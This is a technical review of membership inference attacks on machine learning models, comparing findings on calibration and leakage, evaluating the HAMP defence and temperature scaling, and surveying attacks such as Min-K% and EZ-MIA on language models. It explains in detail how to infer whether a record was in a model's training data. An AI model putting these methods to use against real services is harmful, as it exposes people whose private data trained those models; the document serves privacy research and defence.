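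Limited data also has opposing effects on the attack. With $\Delta$ fixed, a smaller training set makes the attack harder because the scores vary more. But a network trained on fewer examples usually memorises them more, which raises $\Delta$. Zhu and colleagues found this with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. As they increased the number of zeros in the training data from 400 to 2,000, with 2,000 of every other digit, the relative calibration error for zeros fell. It rose when they rotated and stretched the zeros to make them look less like the rest of the data. A small or unusual group may therefore be more exposed even though its model uncertainty is higher.

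The paper's advice, which follows from the three quantities, is to reduce calibration error with regularisation or temperature scaling, increase uncertainty, and return less detail. It suggests deep ensembles as one way to increase uncertainty, but this looks mistaken because Rezaei and colleagues found that ensembles often make attacks easier. This finding fits the theory, since averaging reduces the random differences between training runs that hinder the attacker.

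### Which output reveals most

In the simulations, the full confidence vector helped the attacker most, followed by the true-label confidence and then the prediction set. The full vector must help most, because an attacker who has it can compute the other two. With ten classes and the main example's values, the bound is 0.75 for the full vector and 0.46 for the true-label confidence.

The size of that difference depends on a modelling choice. Zhu and colleagues give both Dirichlet distributions the same parameter total, so when training on the record raises the parameter for the true label, the parameters for the nine wrong labels must shrink. This concentrates the leftover probability on fewer wrong labels, which produces the extra evidence in the full vector. Real networks may behave differently, for example when label smoothing trains them to spread the leftover probability evenly.

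For prediction sets, the leak depends on the threshold. Near zero, every set contains all the labels, and near one, almost every set is empty, so neither extreme tells the attacker anything. The simulated attack worked best at a threshold of 0.6. The Beta distributions show why, if the attacker looks only at whether the set contains the true label:

| Threshold | Set contains true label (record not in training data) | Set contains true label (record in training data) | Advantage |
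|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 90% | 96% | 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 35% | 53% | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 3% | 8% | 0.05 |

A threshold of 0.6 is close to 0.565, the best cut-off for an attacker who knows the exact confidence. Checking whether the true label is in the set is then almost the same test, so it gives the attacker nearly all of the 0.18 advantage. But no service would choose this threshold for records like these, because the sets would usually leave out the right label. At 0.2, the sets contain the right label 90% of the time on new data, as a typical user would want, and the advantage is only a third as large. An attacker could do somewhat better by also using the other labels in the set. For easier records, whose true label usually gets a high probability, a useful threshold could be closer to the most revealing one.

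A service can also randomise the sets by including each label with probability $1/(1+e^{-(p-q)/T})$, where $p$ is the label's probability, $q$ is the threshold and $T$ is the temperature. With a threshold of 0.2 and a temperature of 0.1, a label with a probability of 30% is included 73% of the time. Raising $T$ weakens the attack until each label's inclusion is a coin flip and neither the attacker nor the user learns anything from the set. The theoretical bound for prediction sets is informative only when the sets are randomised this way. For ordinary sets, it is no lower than the bound for the full vector, so the evidence that ordinary sets leak less comes from the simulations.

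Zhu and colleagues conclude that models which return prediction sets are inherently safer than models which return all their probabilities. That is fair as a comparison of the two outputs, but prediction sets add another risk. Developers normally choose the threshold for the sets using separate labelled records, and Cresswell points out that privacy protection applied during training doesn't cover these records. Private prediction sets are meant to fill this gap.

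These advantages all come from simulated attacks, not from attacks on a deployed model. Zhu and colleagues fitted Dirichlet distributions to the scores of a small network trained on 4,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and a larger one trained on STL-10, and found a close match. They then simulated attacks on Dirichlet distributions whose parameters they chose themselves. The fits also pooled the scores of many pictures from one class, whereas the theory describes how one record's score varies across many models. The simulations show what follows if the assumptions hold, but experiments are needed to test whether less confident training protects real members.

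### How HAMP lowers confidence

Chen and Pattabiraman argue that membership inference attacks all detect a model's overconfidence on its training data, though in different ways. Some use the model's scores directly. Others use only the predicted label and test how much they can alter an input before that label changes, since inputs classified with high confidence tend to need larger alterations. On CIFAR-100, the average alteration needed to change the label was 0.342 for training pictures and 0.226 for new ones.

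High Accuracy and Membership Privacy (HAMP) is based on the view that models become overconfident because the usual training targets require complete certainty. It makes two changes to training and one to the model's output.

The first change is to use much softer labels. For a task with $K$ classes, the developer picks a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, sets the correct class's probability so that the label's entropy reaches $\gamma \log K$, and splits the remainder equally among the other classes. On CIFAR-10, $\gamma$ was 0.95, which gives the correct class a target of about 27% and each of the other nine about 8%. The correct class still has the highest target, so the network can learn the right answers.

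Second, a penalty discourages confident predictions in general. For an input $x$ with soft label $y'$, the network with output $F(x)$ minimises

$$D(y' \,\|\, F(x)) - \alpha H(F(x))$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the output and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term pulls the output toward the soft label, while the second rewards any spread-out output, even one that doesn't match the label.

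The third part works after training and replaces the network's scores. For each query, HAMP also runs the network on a random input, such as an image of noise. It then reports the scores from the random input, rearranged to match the ranking in the real prediction. In an example from the paper, the network scores three classes at 85%, 5% and 10% for the query and 20%, 30% and 50% for the noise, so the user receives 50%, 20% and 30%. The top answer and the ranking of the other classes stay the same.

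### Results on five datasets

Chen and Pattabiraman tested nine attacks on models trained on shopping records, hospital records, location check-ins, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The attackers knew how the HAMP defence works, trained their shadow models with it, and knew half of the training set's members. The most successful attack in each case had an average true positive rate of 13.48% without a defence and 0.8% with HAMP, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. HAMP lowered the models' accuracy by 0.46 percentage points on average and by 1.1 at most.

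HAMP also resisted an attacker who tampered with the training data by inserting eight wrongly labelled copies of each target picture. These copies make the correctly labelled original easier to detect if it is a member. On CIFAR-10, the tampering raised the TPR from 8.23% to 52.44% against an undefended model, but the TPR against HAMP was 0.34%.

To find out which parts mattered, Chen and Pattabiraman switched them on separately for Purchase100, the shopping data:

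| Parts in use | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.36% | 80.85% | 14.37% |
| Soft labels | 94.58% | 81.75% | 4.76% |
| Entropy penalty | 98.06% | 81.10% | 3.39% |
| Replaced scores | 99.36% | 80.85% | 8.51% |
| Soft labels and penalty | 91.12% | 81.15% | 1.86% |
| All three | 91.12% | 81.15% | 0.40% |

The soft labels reduced both the generalisation gap and the model's confidence, so their benefit could come from either change. The entropy penalty is better evidence that overconfidence matters, because the TPR fell by three quarters even though the gap shrank only from 18.5 to 17.0 points.

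Replacing the scores was the least effective part on its own. The attack kept more than half of its true positive rate even though the reported scores no longer described the input, because the order of the labels still carries information about membership. Hiding an overconfident model's scores is therefore much less effective than training the model differently.

Later tests of HAMP were less favourable. For *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr rebuilt it on CIFAR-10 and tuned it to an accuracy of about 88%. Ordinary LiRA identified 2.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. They then tried an attack that uses the model's predicted labels instead of its confidence scores. It submits 18 shifted or mirrored versions of a picture and records which ones the model classifies correctly. A simple classifier trained on shadow models turns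 the 18 results into a membership score. This attack identified almost three times as many members as LiRA.

They also tested the pictures most at risk, using 500 that they had deliberately mislabelled. The label-based attack identified 28.5% of those in the training data. LiRA did more than twice as well when they switched off the score replacement and left only the less confident training. Without any defence, an attacker could identify all of them. Less confident training therefore gives partial protection, and the average over a dataset doesn't show how exposed the most unusual records remain.

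### Are HAMP's scores still calibrated?

The opposing view implies that a model can become safer by becoming better calibrated. HAMP doesn't show this, because it goes far past the point where confidence matches accuracy. An extended version of the paper by Chen and Pattabiraman gives the average entropy of the model's predictions, and a high entropy rules out a high top score. With ten classes, for example, an output with an entropy of 2.03 can't give any class more than 38%. The same limit applies to the average confidence over many predictions. Taking the entropies to be in natural logarithms, the figures for non-members imply the following:

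| Dataset | Accuracy without HAMP | Accuracy with HAMP | Highest possible average confidence with HAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100 | 80.85% | 81.15% | 9% |
| Texas100 | 54.80% | 54.40% | 9% |
| Location30 | 57.40% | 56.30% | 35% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.56% | 58.92% | 21% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.72% | 86.28% | 38% |

HAMP replaces overconfidence with severe underconfidence. A model's ECE is never smaller than the difference between its average confidence and its accuracy, so the ECE of a model trained with HAMP must be at least 48 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and at least 72 on Purchase100. For comparison, the badly overconfident dog classifier that Hintersdorf and colleagues started from had an ECE of 25 points.

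The entropies also suggest a different reason for the protection, which is that HAMP makes members and non-members almost indistinguishable. On Purchase100, the average entropy without HAMP was 0.389 for members and 0.576 for non-members. With HAMP, it was 4.485 and 4.490. The model also became less confident on both groups, but an attack on the scores would fail even without that change if the two groups' scores were indistinguishable.

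A developer could correct underconfidence alone by scaling the scores back up. But the replacement step takes each reported confidence from a random input, so it has no connection with how likely the answer is to be right. A user who receives 50% for one picture and 40% for another has no reason to trust the first answer more, and no later adjustment can restore the missing information. *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense* (2025), which proposes a rival method, makes the related criticism that HAMP suppresses confidence uniformly, regardless of how uncertain the model is about each query.

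Chen and Pattabiraman acknowledge that randomised scores may be less useful, but argue that they remain meaningful because the labels stay in the same order. That order is enough for someone who wants a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, but it doesn't help a doctor decide whether the first one is safe to act on.

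## Why the two findings differ

The two groups measured calibration on different data. Hintersdorf and colleagues found that a better-calibrated network can leak more. They computed the ECE on test pictures, which their networks had never trained on. Zhu and colleagues concluded that better calibration reduces the leak, but they defined their relative calibration error $\Delta$ on models that had trained on the record under attack.

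Zhu and colleagues' conclusion follows largely from their definition of error. In their formulas, the confidence distributions with and without the record differ only through $\Delta$. When $\Delta$ is zero, the two distributions are identical, and no attacker can tell them apart. Zero error in this sense means that training on the record had no detectable effect on the model's confidence, which an ECE of zero on test data does not imply.

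### Calibration on the training data

Computing the ECE on the training records wouldn't reconcile the two measures, because the ECE compares confidence with the recorded labels, while $\Delta$ compares it with the probability the model should have assigned to the label.

A network might be trained to classify photographs so blurry that each is equally likely to show a cat or a dog. It memorises the labels of its training photographs and predicts them with 99% confidence, but reports 50% confidence on new photographs. Its ECE is 1 point on the training photographs, where its answers always match the recorded labels, and zero on new ones. Yet $\Delta$ is 0.98, and an attacker can separate members from non-members perfectly.

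Real networks resemble this one on their training data. In *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) found that networks trained with the usual cross-entropy loss typically have an ECE near zero on their training data, across architectures, model sizes and training times. Most of their evidence comes from the simple task of telling cars from trucks in synthetic pictures, and they acknowledge exceptions. In one run, a network was at first well calibrated on both training and new pictures. Once it began to fit the training pictures better than new ones, it became overconfident only on the new ones. By the end, its ECE on new pictures was close to its error rate on them.

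When Chen and Pattabiraman write that models are overconfident on their training data, they must mean that the models are more confident on those records than they would have been without training on them. They can't mean overconfident in the ECE sense, because if a network classifies 99% of its training records correctly, its average confidence on them can exceed its accuracy by at most one percentage point.

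### How much a calibrated network must leak

If a network is calibrated on members and on non-members separately, its scores must reveal at least as much about membership as its generalisation gap does. Neither research group makes this argument. Let $S$ be the network's highest score and $g$ the generalisation gap.

1. Average confidence equals training accuracy on members and test accuracy on non-members, so the two averages differ by $g$.
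2. Since $S$ lies between 0 and 1, its average is the area under the curve of $P(S > t)$:

$$E[S] = \int_0^1 P(S > t)\,dt$$

3. Subtracting the non-members' average from the members' gives

$$g = \int_0^1 \big[P(S > t \mid \text{member}) - P(S > t \mid \text{non-member})\big]\,dt$$

4. The expression in brackets is the advantage of an attack that flags every record with confidence above $t$. Its average over all thresholds is $g$, so at least one threshold has an advantage of $g$ or more.

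The gap attack also has an advantage of $g$, but it needs the record's true label to check whether the model answered correctly. The threshold attack here needs only the highest score.

The argument also puts Hintersdorf and colleagues' claim about overconfidence in algebraic form. If the network is calibrated on members but overconfident on new data by $o$ points on average, its average confidence on the two groups differs by only $g - o$, and the guaranteed advantage shrinks to the same amount. Removing the overconfidence without changing the accuracy gap restores the guaranteed advantage to $g$.

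Calibration on new data alone guarantees nothing. Take again the invented network that classifies every training record correctly and 60% of new ones, so that $g$ is 40 points. Here are four ways it might report its confidence, with the best possible advantage for an attacker who sees only the top score and for one who also knows the true label and its probability:

| Confidence on members | Confidence on new records | ECE on new records | Advantage, top score only | Advantage, label known |
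|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 40 points | 0 | 40 points |
| 100% | 60% | 0 | 100 points | 100 points |
| 100% | 100% if right, almost 0% if wrong | almost 0 | 40 points | 40 points |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0 | 40 points |

The last three versions are all calibrated on new data, but the top score leaks everything in one, 40 points in another and nothing in the third. The version that leaks nothing always gives its test accuracy as its top score, so it is badly underconfident on members of its training set.

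As Hintersdorf and colleagues argue, overconfidence protects the first version, but some of that protection works only against an attacker who sees just the top score. An attacker who also knows the true label can spot wrong answers given with 100% confidence, all of which come from non-members. Hintersdorf and colleagues' three attacks ignore the true label, whereas Zhu and colleagues' attacker always knows it, as in the standard membership inference game.

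In *What You See is What You Get*, Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022) connect calibration and leakage in the other direction. They study training methods for which any measurement of a record and the model, scaled between 0 and 1, has nearly the same average on training data as on new data. A membership attack is one such measurement, so if the averages never differ by more than $\delta$, no attack has an advantage above $\delta$. They show that sufficiently stable training guarantees such a bound, and that calibration then carries over from training data to new data.

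A large difference between the two ECEs is therefore a sign of leakage. The difference can't exceed $2\delta$, so a network with an ECE of zero on members and 25 points on new data must allow some attack with an advantage of at least 12.5 points. The attack may require the true label.

### Checking the argument against published results

Hintersdorf and colleagues' dog-breed networks allow a rough check. Their paper doesn't list the average confidence on new pictures, but it can be calculated from the false-positive rates and the average scores of the pictures that the attack flagged and rejected. The last column gives the advantage of the maximum-score attack:

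| Network | Generalisation gap | Average confidence on new pictures | Accuracy on new pictures | Attack advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 38.8 points | 85.2% | 59.7% | 45.0 points |
| Label smoothing | 35.0 points | 59.4% | 64.7% | 57.8 points |
| L2 regularization | 25.9 points | 59.8% | 48.2% | 17.5 points |

With label smoothing, average confidence on new pictures fell by 26 points. On training pictures it probably fell by only about 10, because the smoothed labels set a target of roughly 90%. The difference between the two averages therefore grew from about 14 points to about 31, and the top score became a better indicator of whether a picture was in the training data, even though the generalisation gap narrowed.

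L2 regularization also brought confidence on new pictures closer to accuracy, and it weakened the attack. This isn't good evidence that calibration protects members, because the network also stopped fitting its training data closely. The attack's advantage was smaller than the gap, which is consistent with the argument above because the network was still overconfident on new pictures by 11.6 points. If it was calibrated on its training pictures, the argument guaranteed an advantage of only 14.3 points.

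The label-smoothed and L2-regularized networks are the most useful to compare. Their average confidence on new pictures was almost identical, but the label-smoothed network leaked more than three times as much about its training data. The difference came from the training pictures, which only the label-smoothed network had learned almost completely.

The Laplace approximation comes closest to changing calibration alone, and it left the attack on the dog-breed network as successful as before. This is probably because it lowered the scores without much changing which pictures scored highest. The standard network's advantage was already above its gap of 38.8 points, so meeting the calibration condition didn't require any further leak.

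The CIFAR-10 network with L2 regularization is an extreme case. Its gap was 10.4 points and its ECE was 17.0, so overconfidence could hide the whole gap from an attacker who used only the top score. The maximum-score attack's advantage was 1.6 points, while the gap attack's would have been 10.4.

A developer can reduce overconfidence on new data in two ways, which have opposite effects on privacy. The first is to raise accuracy on new data towards training accuracy, for example by training on more data or on more varied copies of the pictures. Carrell and colleagues found that the difference between a network's ECE on new data and on training data is usually no larger than its generalisation gap. Closing the gap therefore improves calibration, and it also removes one source of leakage. The second way is to lower confidence on new data while the gap stays open, which makes the gap visible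 in the confidence scores.

Regularization can weaken membership inference attacks or strengthen them. *On the Effectiveness of Regularization Against Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) reports that random image cropping was an effective defence, whereas label smoothing improved both generalization and the attacks. It also reports that weight decay, which is closely related to L2 regularization, was ineffective. But Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, report that strong L2 regularization was one of only two defences that meaningfully reduced leakage. The strength of the penalty may explain the disagreement, since the L2 penalty that worked for Hintersdorf and colleagues also greatly reduced model accuracy.

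None of this predicts the TPR at a very low FPR. In Chen and Pattabiraman's experiments, label smoothing had mixed effects on that measure even though it narrowed the gap on both datasets, from 22 to 19 points on Texas100 and from 18.5 to 13.9 on Purchase100.

### Why temperature scaling can't hide members

Temperature scaling looks like the ideal way to isolate the effect of calibration, because it changes a network's confidence without changing its weights or its answers. But for an attacker who sees all the scores, the result is known in advance. Dividing every logit by $T$ is reversible. If the service returns scores $q_1, \dots, q_K$, the original probabilities are

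$$p_k = \frac{q_k^{\,T}}{\sum_j q_j^{\,T}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. With a temperature of 2, the user receives 51%, 31% and 19%. Squaring these scores and rescaling them to total 100% recovers the original probabilities, apart from rounding error. The attacker doesn't need to know the temperature if the shadow models use the same one, since their scores change in the same way as the target's.

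*Students Parrot Their Teachers* (2023) makes this point about distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher" model's outputs. An attacker can multiply the student's logits by the temperature to reverse the scaling, and the paper adds that LiRA is unaffected by scale anyway. An earlier study found that high temperatures reduced leakage, but the paper suggests that the lower accuracy of those students may have been the cause.

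An attacker who uses only the top score can still lose information. Suppose a network scores one picture at 60%, 20% and 20%, and another at 55%, 44% and 1%. At a temperature of 2, the top scores become 46% and 49%, which reverses their order. A fixed threshold can then classify the pictures differently than before, although the full list of scores contains the same information.

This explains an odd result in Hintersdorf and colleagues' experiments. They applied a temperature of 10 to their standard networks and measured the AUROC of two attacks:

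| | Maximum score, before | Maximum score, after | Top three scores, before | Top three scores, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Dogs | 78.12% | 69.80% | 78.29% | 79.60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.50% | 73.61% | 77.14% | 80.35% |

The temperature weakened the attack that used one score but not the one that used three. The ratios between three scores still reveal the differences between the top logits, even though three scores out of 120 aren't enough to reconstruct the full list. The three-score attack may have improved slightly because its small network learned more easily from scores that weren't crowded near 0% and 100%.

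Zhu and colleagues nevertheless recommend temperature scaling as a defence because it reduces calibration error. In their main example, training on the record raises average confidence from 50% to 60%. If we assume two classes, a temperature of 2 brings the 60% down to about 56%, so $\Delta$ falls from 0.2 to 0.12. But the scores also vary less from model to model, so the smaller difference is just as easy to detect. The attacker can get the same true-positive and false-positive rates as before by moving the cut-off from 56.5% to 53.3%. The theory predicts a smaller leak because it lowers $\Delta$ while holding the variation fixed, but temperature scaling reduces both.

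The same reasoning applies to any recalibration that a service computes from the finished model's scores alone. It can't give an attacker who already had all the scores any new information about the training records, and if it's reversible, it can't hide any either. Temperature scaling also doesn't affect attacks that use only the predicted label, because it never changes the label. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found such attacks as effective as attacks that use confidence scores. Any real effect of calibration on privacy must therefore come mainly from methods that change the model itself or remove information from its output, as rounding does.

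### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would vary calibration while holding accuracy and memorisation fixed, and would attack every network with LiRA. It might work like this:

1. Train many networks on random halves of a dataset, so that for every record some networks have trained on it and others haven't.
2. Repeat this with several training methods that reach the same training and test accuracy but have different ECEs on new data.
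3. Check that the methods also match in how much more often networks classify a record correctly after training on it.
4. Run LiRA with shadow models trained by the same method as the target, and report the TPR at 0.1% FPR over several random seeds. Run an attack that ignores the true label alongside it.
5. Include temperature-scaled copies of each network. If an attack's success changes on these copies, the cause is a limitation of the attack, because the full scores contain the same information.

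The second step is the hardest, because methods that improve calibration during training often change accuracy too, as label smoothing did. The experimenter also cannot hold every kind of memorisation fixed, because if training on a record changed the confidence scores in exactly the same way under every method, LiRA would show no difference between the methods. The experiment should match networks on how well they memorise labels and let their confidence vary.

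It should also record how much confidence varies between networks, because Zhu and colleagues assume that training on a record shifts the average confidence on that record without changing the parameter that controls this variation. But Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* that training on a record often makes networks agree much more closely about it, and that LiRA exploits this.

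A difference in spread alone can expose a member, as an invented example shows. Suppose the log-odds of a record's true label are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 2 for networks that haven't trained on the record and 0.5 for those that have. Average confidence is 50% in both groups, so $\Delta$ is zero if 50% is also the warranted probability. But an attacker who guesses "member" whenever confidence is between 30% and 70% has an advantage of 0.58.

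No published study appears to have run the full experiment, though Dodd and colleagues come closest. They used LiRA to attack image classifiers of ten architectures across four datasets, and looked for signs of vulnerability in each target's losses. The best predictor was the share of non-members that a simple loss threshold could rule out while misclassifying very few members. It predicted LiRA's TPR at 0.1% FPR with a typical error of 3.6 percentage points. The most exposed members had a low loss on the target but a high loss on networks that hadn't trained on them.

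A very high loss means that the network gave the true label almost no probability, usually because it was confidently wrong. The result suggests that overconfident mistakes on new data accompany a larger leak under LiRA, contrary to what Hintersdorf and colleagues found with weaker attacks. But Dodd and colleagues compared different architectures and datasets, and didn't vary calibration on its own. Harder datasets could produce both more confident mistakes and more memorisation.

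In *Evaluating the Dynamics of Membership Privacy in Deep Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) saved networks every 10 epochs (passes through the training data) over 400 epochs and estimated an attack's TPR and FPR for each record at every stage. Records that were harder to learn, including those with higher model uncertainty, tended to be more vulnerable. Zhu and colleagues' theory predicts the opposite when $\Delta$ is fixed, but harder records probably also have a larger $\Delta$. Measuring both ECEs and $\Delta$ at these stages would show whether leakage grows along with overconfidence on new data, though accuracy and memorisation would also be changing.

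## How much language models' token probabilities reveal about training text

A language model works like an image classifier with a very large number of classes. At each step it gives a probability to every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. It therefore produces 100 sets of scores for a 100-token letter, whereas an image classifier produces one set for a picture. The extra scores could make training text easier to identify than training pictures, and it often is easier when a developer has adapted a finished model to a small dataset. But most attacks do little better than guessing on the web text in a model's original training data.

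These attacks require a service that accepts a text and returns the probability of each token in it. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Lu, Chi and colleagues, 2025) lists Gemini and Grok among the commercial services that allow this, along with popular software for running open models. Attackers who receive only generated text need other methods.

### From token probabilities to a membership score

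Suppose a company has fine-tuned a model, which means training an existing model further on the company's own data. An attacker wants to know whether that data included the sentence "The neighbours' parrot speaks fluent Welsh". The attacker submits the sentence and notes the probability of each word given the words before it, then does the same with the base model, the public model that the company started from. With invented numbers, and treating each word as one token, the results might be:

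| Word | Fine-tuned model | Base model | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| neighbours' | 1% | 2% | −0.69 |
| parrot | 4% | 1% | +1.39 |
| speaks | 10% | 5% | +0.69 |
| fluent | 60% | 50% | +0.18 |
| Welsh | 8% | 2% | +1.39 |

The simplest score is the average log-probability of the $n$ tokens:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The fine-tuned model's average log-probability per token for the sentence is −2.63. With the sign reversed, this average is the model's loss on the sentence, so labelling sentences with high averages as training members is the same threshold attack that Yeom and colleagues studied in classifiers.

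It also has the same weakness with easy records. Almost any model might give the stock phrase "Thank you for your help" an average of −0.6, well above the parrot sentence's. *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models* (Zare Zade, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) attributes many false positives to such short, simple texts.

The Min-K% attack averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely K% of tokens in a text. With K set to 40, it would average those of "neighbours'" and "parrot" and give a score of −3.91. The reasoning is that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few very improbable tokens, and training on the text makes those tokens more probable. Min-K%++ refines this by first adjusting each token's log-probability for the model's whole distribution at that position, since some positions are harder to predict than others.

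The third approach subtracts the base model's average, −3.22, from the fine-tuned model's. The parrot sentence scores 0.59, while the stock phrase scores about zero because both models assign it nearly the same probability. This is the difficulty calibration of Watson and colleagues with a single reference model. It is easy to apply when a company has fine-tuned a public model, but much harder to apply to the original training data, because the attacker would need a similar model trained on similar text that excludes the text in question.

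### Benchmarks that don't require the model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, usually on text from the web. To test an attack on pretraining data, researchers need comparable texts that the model did not train on, but developers rarely set suitable ones aside. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, treats Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members of the training data and articles from 2023 onwards as non-members.

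An attacker can tell that an article about an event in 2023 is a non-member without querying any model. Das and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the articles' word counts. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier identified 94.7% of the members at a false positive rate of 5%, far more than the best attack that the benchmark's developers had tested on it.

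MIMIR, a later benchmark, avoids the date problem by using the Pile, a public text collection already divided into training and validation parts. Its makers removed validation texts that overlapped too much with the training part, which introduced a subtler difference between the two. If the collection contains two copies of a rare document, deduplication removes one when both are in the training part, but both remain when they are in the validation part, because the makers compared validation texts only with training texts. Meeus and colleagues found that a word-count classifier could reach an AUROC of 0.86 on some versions of the benchmark.

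Flawed benchmarks can also make attacks look weaker than they are. Duan and colleagues found that members and non-members in the Pile overlap substantially, so a text labeled a non-member may consist largely of passages that the model did train on. They also tested the main attacks on models of several sizes and texts from several domains. Most of the attacks did barely better than random guessing, as Nik Khah (2026) recounts in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*.

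Some researchers still report substantial leaks from pretraining data. Brave's *Membership Privacy Risks in LLMs* describes CAMIA, an attack that tracks how the model's uncertainty changes through a text. A high probability for "Potter" after "Harry" is poor evidence of memorisation if the passage has already mentioned Harry Potter several times, but better evidence if nothing earlier in the passage suggests the name. Against a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, CAMIA raised the true positive rate on scientific papers from 20.11% to 32.00% at a false positive rate of 1%.

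That would be a serious leak, but the test used MIMIR. The AUROC of 0.86 applies only to some versions of that benchmark, so it doesn't prove that CAMIA was detecting differences between the two sets of papers. Ruling out that possibility would require testing the same papers with a classifier that has no access to the model.

### Comparing text from before and after a checkpoint

*CheckMIABench* offers a cleaner test, using a copy of the model saved partway through training, called a checkpoint. The members are texts the model processed before the checkpoint, and the non-members are texts it processed just after. Developers shuffle the training text before they start, so both groups contain the same kind of text. The method works only for models whose developers have published the training data, its order and intermediate checkpoints.

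The Pythia and OLMo families meet these conditions. For Pythia, the benchmark uses the checkpoint at step 97,000. It draws members from the training data used before that step and non-members from the data used in the next 1,500 steps. For the OLMo model with 7 billion parameters, it uses the checkpoint at step 400,000. Each test compares 1,000 members with 1,000 non-members. The researchers also trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart from the texts alone. These classifiers had AUROCs between 0.490 and 0.505, close to chance, so the groups had no obvious differences.

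The attacks did no better:

| Model | Attacks tested | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters | 6 | 0.487–0.513 | 0.6%–2.5% |
| OLMo, 7 billion parameters | 5 | 0.490–0.521 | 0.9%–1.9% |

Guessing would give 0.5 and 1%. The attack that reached a TPR of 2.5% adds noise to the model's weights. It did that well only on the smallest Pythia model, and its TPR on the largest was 0.6%.

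With 1,000 texts in each group, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.013, so the test could miss a very small leak. The test also draws texts at random, though some kinds of text, such as computer code, may leak more than average. It includes only attacks that need little compute. *CheckMIABench* cites work by Hayes and colleagues showing that much stronger attacks can succeed even on pretraining data. Few attackers could afford these attacks, which require pretraining many reference models, like the shadow models in LiRA.

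### How many copies leave a trace

Web text is often duplicated, and a model trained on a sentence a thousand times might reveal more about it than one trained on it once. Nik Khah tested this with OLMo-2 and Pythia, using a public index that gives the exact number of times a sentence occurs in each model family's training data.

The test sentences were 10 to 16 words long and came from the middle of six classic novels. Nik Khah made most of the non-members by replacing one word in such a sentence with a near-synonym, such as "house" with "cottage", and confirming that the new version never occurs in the data. A second set used twelve famous lines, such as the openings of novels. These are the AUROCs of the loss attack against an OLMo-2 model with 1 billion parameters:

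| Member sentences | Copies in the training data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| From the middle of novels | 1–9 | 0.66 |
| From the middle of novels | 10–99 | 0.59 |
| From the middle of novels | 100–999 | 0.57 |
| Famous lines | 1,192 (median) | 0.83 |

Repetition made no detectable difference up to 999 copies. Even the modest scores in the first three rows are poor evidence of memorisation, because the non-members are edited sentences that read slightly unnaturally. The model gave the original sentence a higher probability than the edited one in more than 90% of pairs, and the margin was about the same for sentences with one copy as for sentences with a hundred. Jane Austen's original word usually fits better than a substitute, so a model can give her sentence a higher probability without having memorised it.

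Nik Khah compared OLMo-2 and Pythia on the same sentences. A sentence from *Moby Dick* might occur 100 times in OLMo-2's training data and ten times in Pythia's. If repetition matters, OLMo-2 should give it a relatively higher probability. Across 747 sentences, each compared only with others from the same novel, the rank correlation between the difference in copies and the difference in loss was −0.08 for models with about 7 billion parameters. The correlation was in the expected direction, but exposure explained less than 1% of the variation. For models with 12 and 13 billion parameters, the correlation was −0.07, which could be chance.

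The result for famous lines is stronger but harder to interpret. The test used twelve lines and ten edited versions, so the 95% interval is wide (0.65 to 0.98), and ten non-members are too few to measure a low false positive rate. When Nik Khah replaced the edited lines with newly written modern sentences, the AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.94 although the members were the same. Famous lines are also common in both families' training data, so comparing the families can't separate the effect of repetition from whatever else makes a line famous.

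The advantage of the famous originals over their edited versions grew from 0.55 to 0.93 in average log-probability per token as the models grew from 1 billion to 13 billion parameters. This increase does point to memorisation, because the lines were equally famous for every model and so fame alone can't explain it. Much larger models might therefore reveal sentences with far fewer copies in the training data.

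### Why fine-tuned models leak more

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, and developers often train on them several times. Researchers can also divide a dataset at random before training, which avoids the problems with dates and duplicates.

Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, developed an attack called EZ-MIA that looks only at positions where the model's top prediction is wrong. At each of these positions it compares the log-probability of the actual token in the fine-tuned and base models. It then adds up all the increases, adds up all the decreases, and divides the first total by the second:

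$$\text{EZ} = \frac{\text{sum of increases}}{\text{sum of decreases}}$$

In the parrot example, suppose the fine-tuned model's top prediction is right only for "fluent". The increases for "parrot", "speaks" and "Welsh" total 3.47 and the decrease for "neighbours'" is 0.69, so the score is 5. If the total increase and decrease were equal, the score would be 1.

The reason for ignoring correct predictions is that training leaves its largest traces on words the model predicts badly. When a model trains on a token to which it gives probability $p$, the gradient on that token's logit is proportional to $1 - p$. At the start of fine-tuning, $1 - p$ is 0.99 for "parrot" but only 0.5 for "fluent". The words the model predicted badly may still not be its top prediction after training.

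Measurements support this explanation. In a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the correct token had moved up the model's ranking at 69% of wrongly predicted positions in members and 52% in non-members. At correctly predicted positions, the shares were 32% and 28%.

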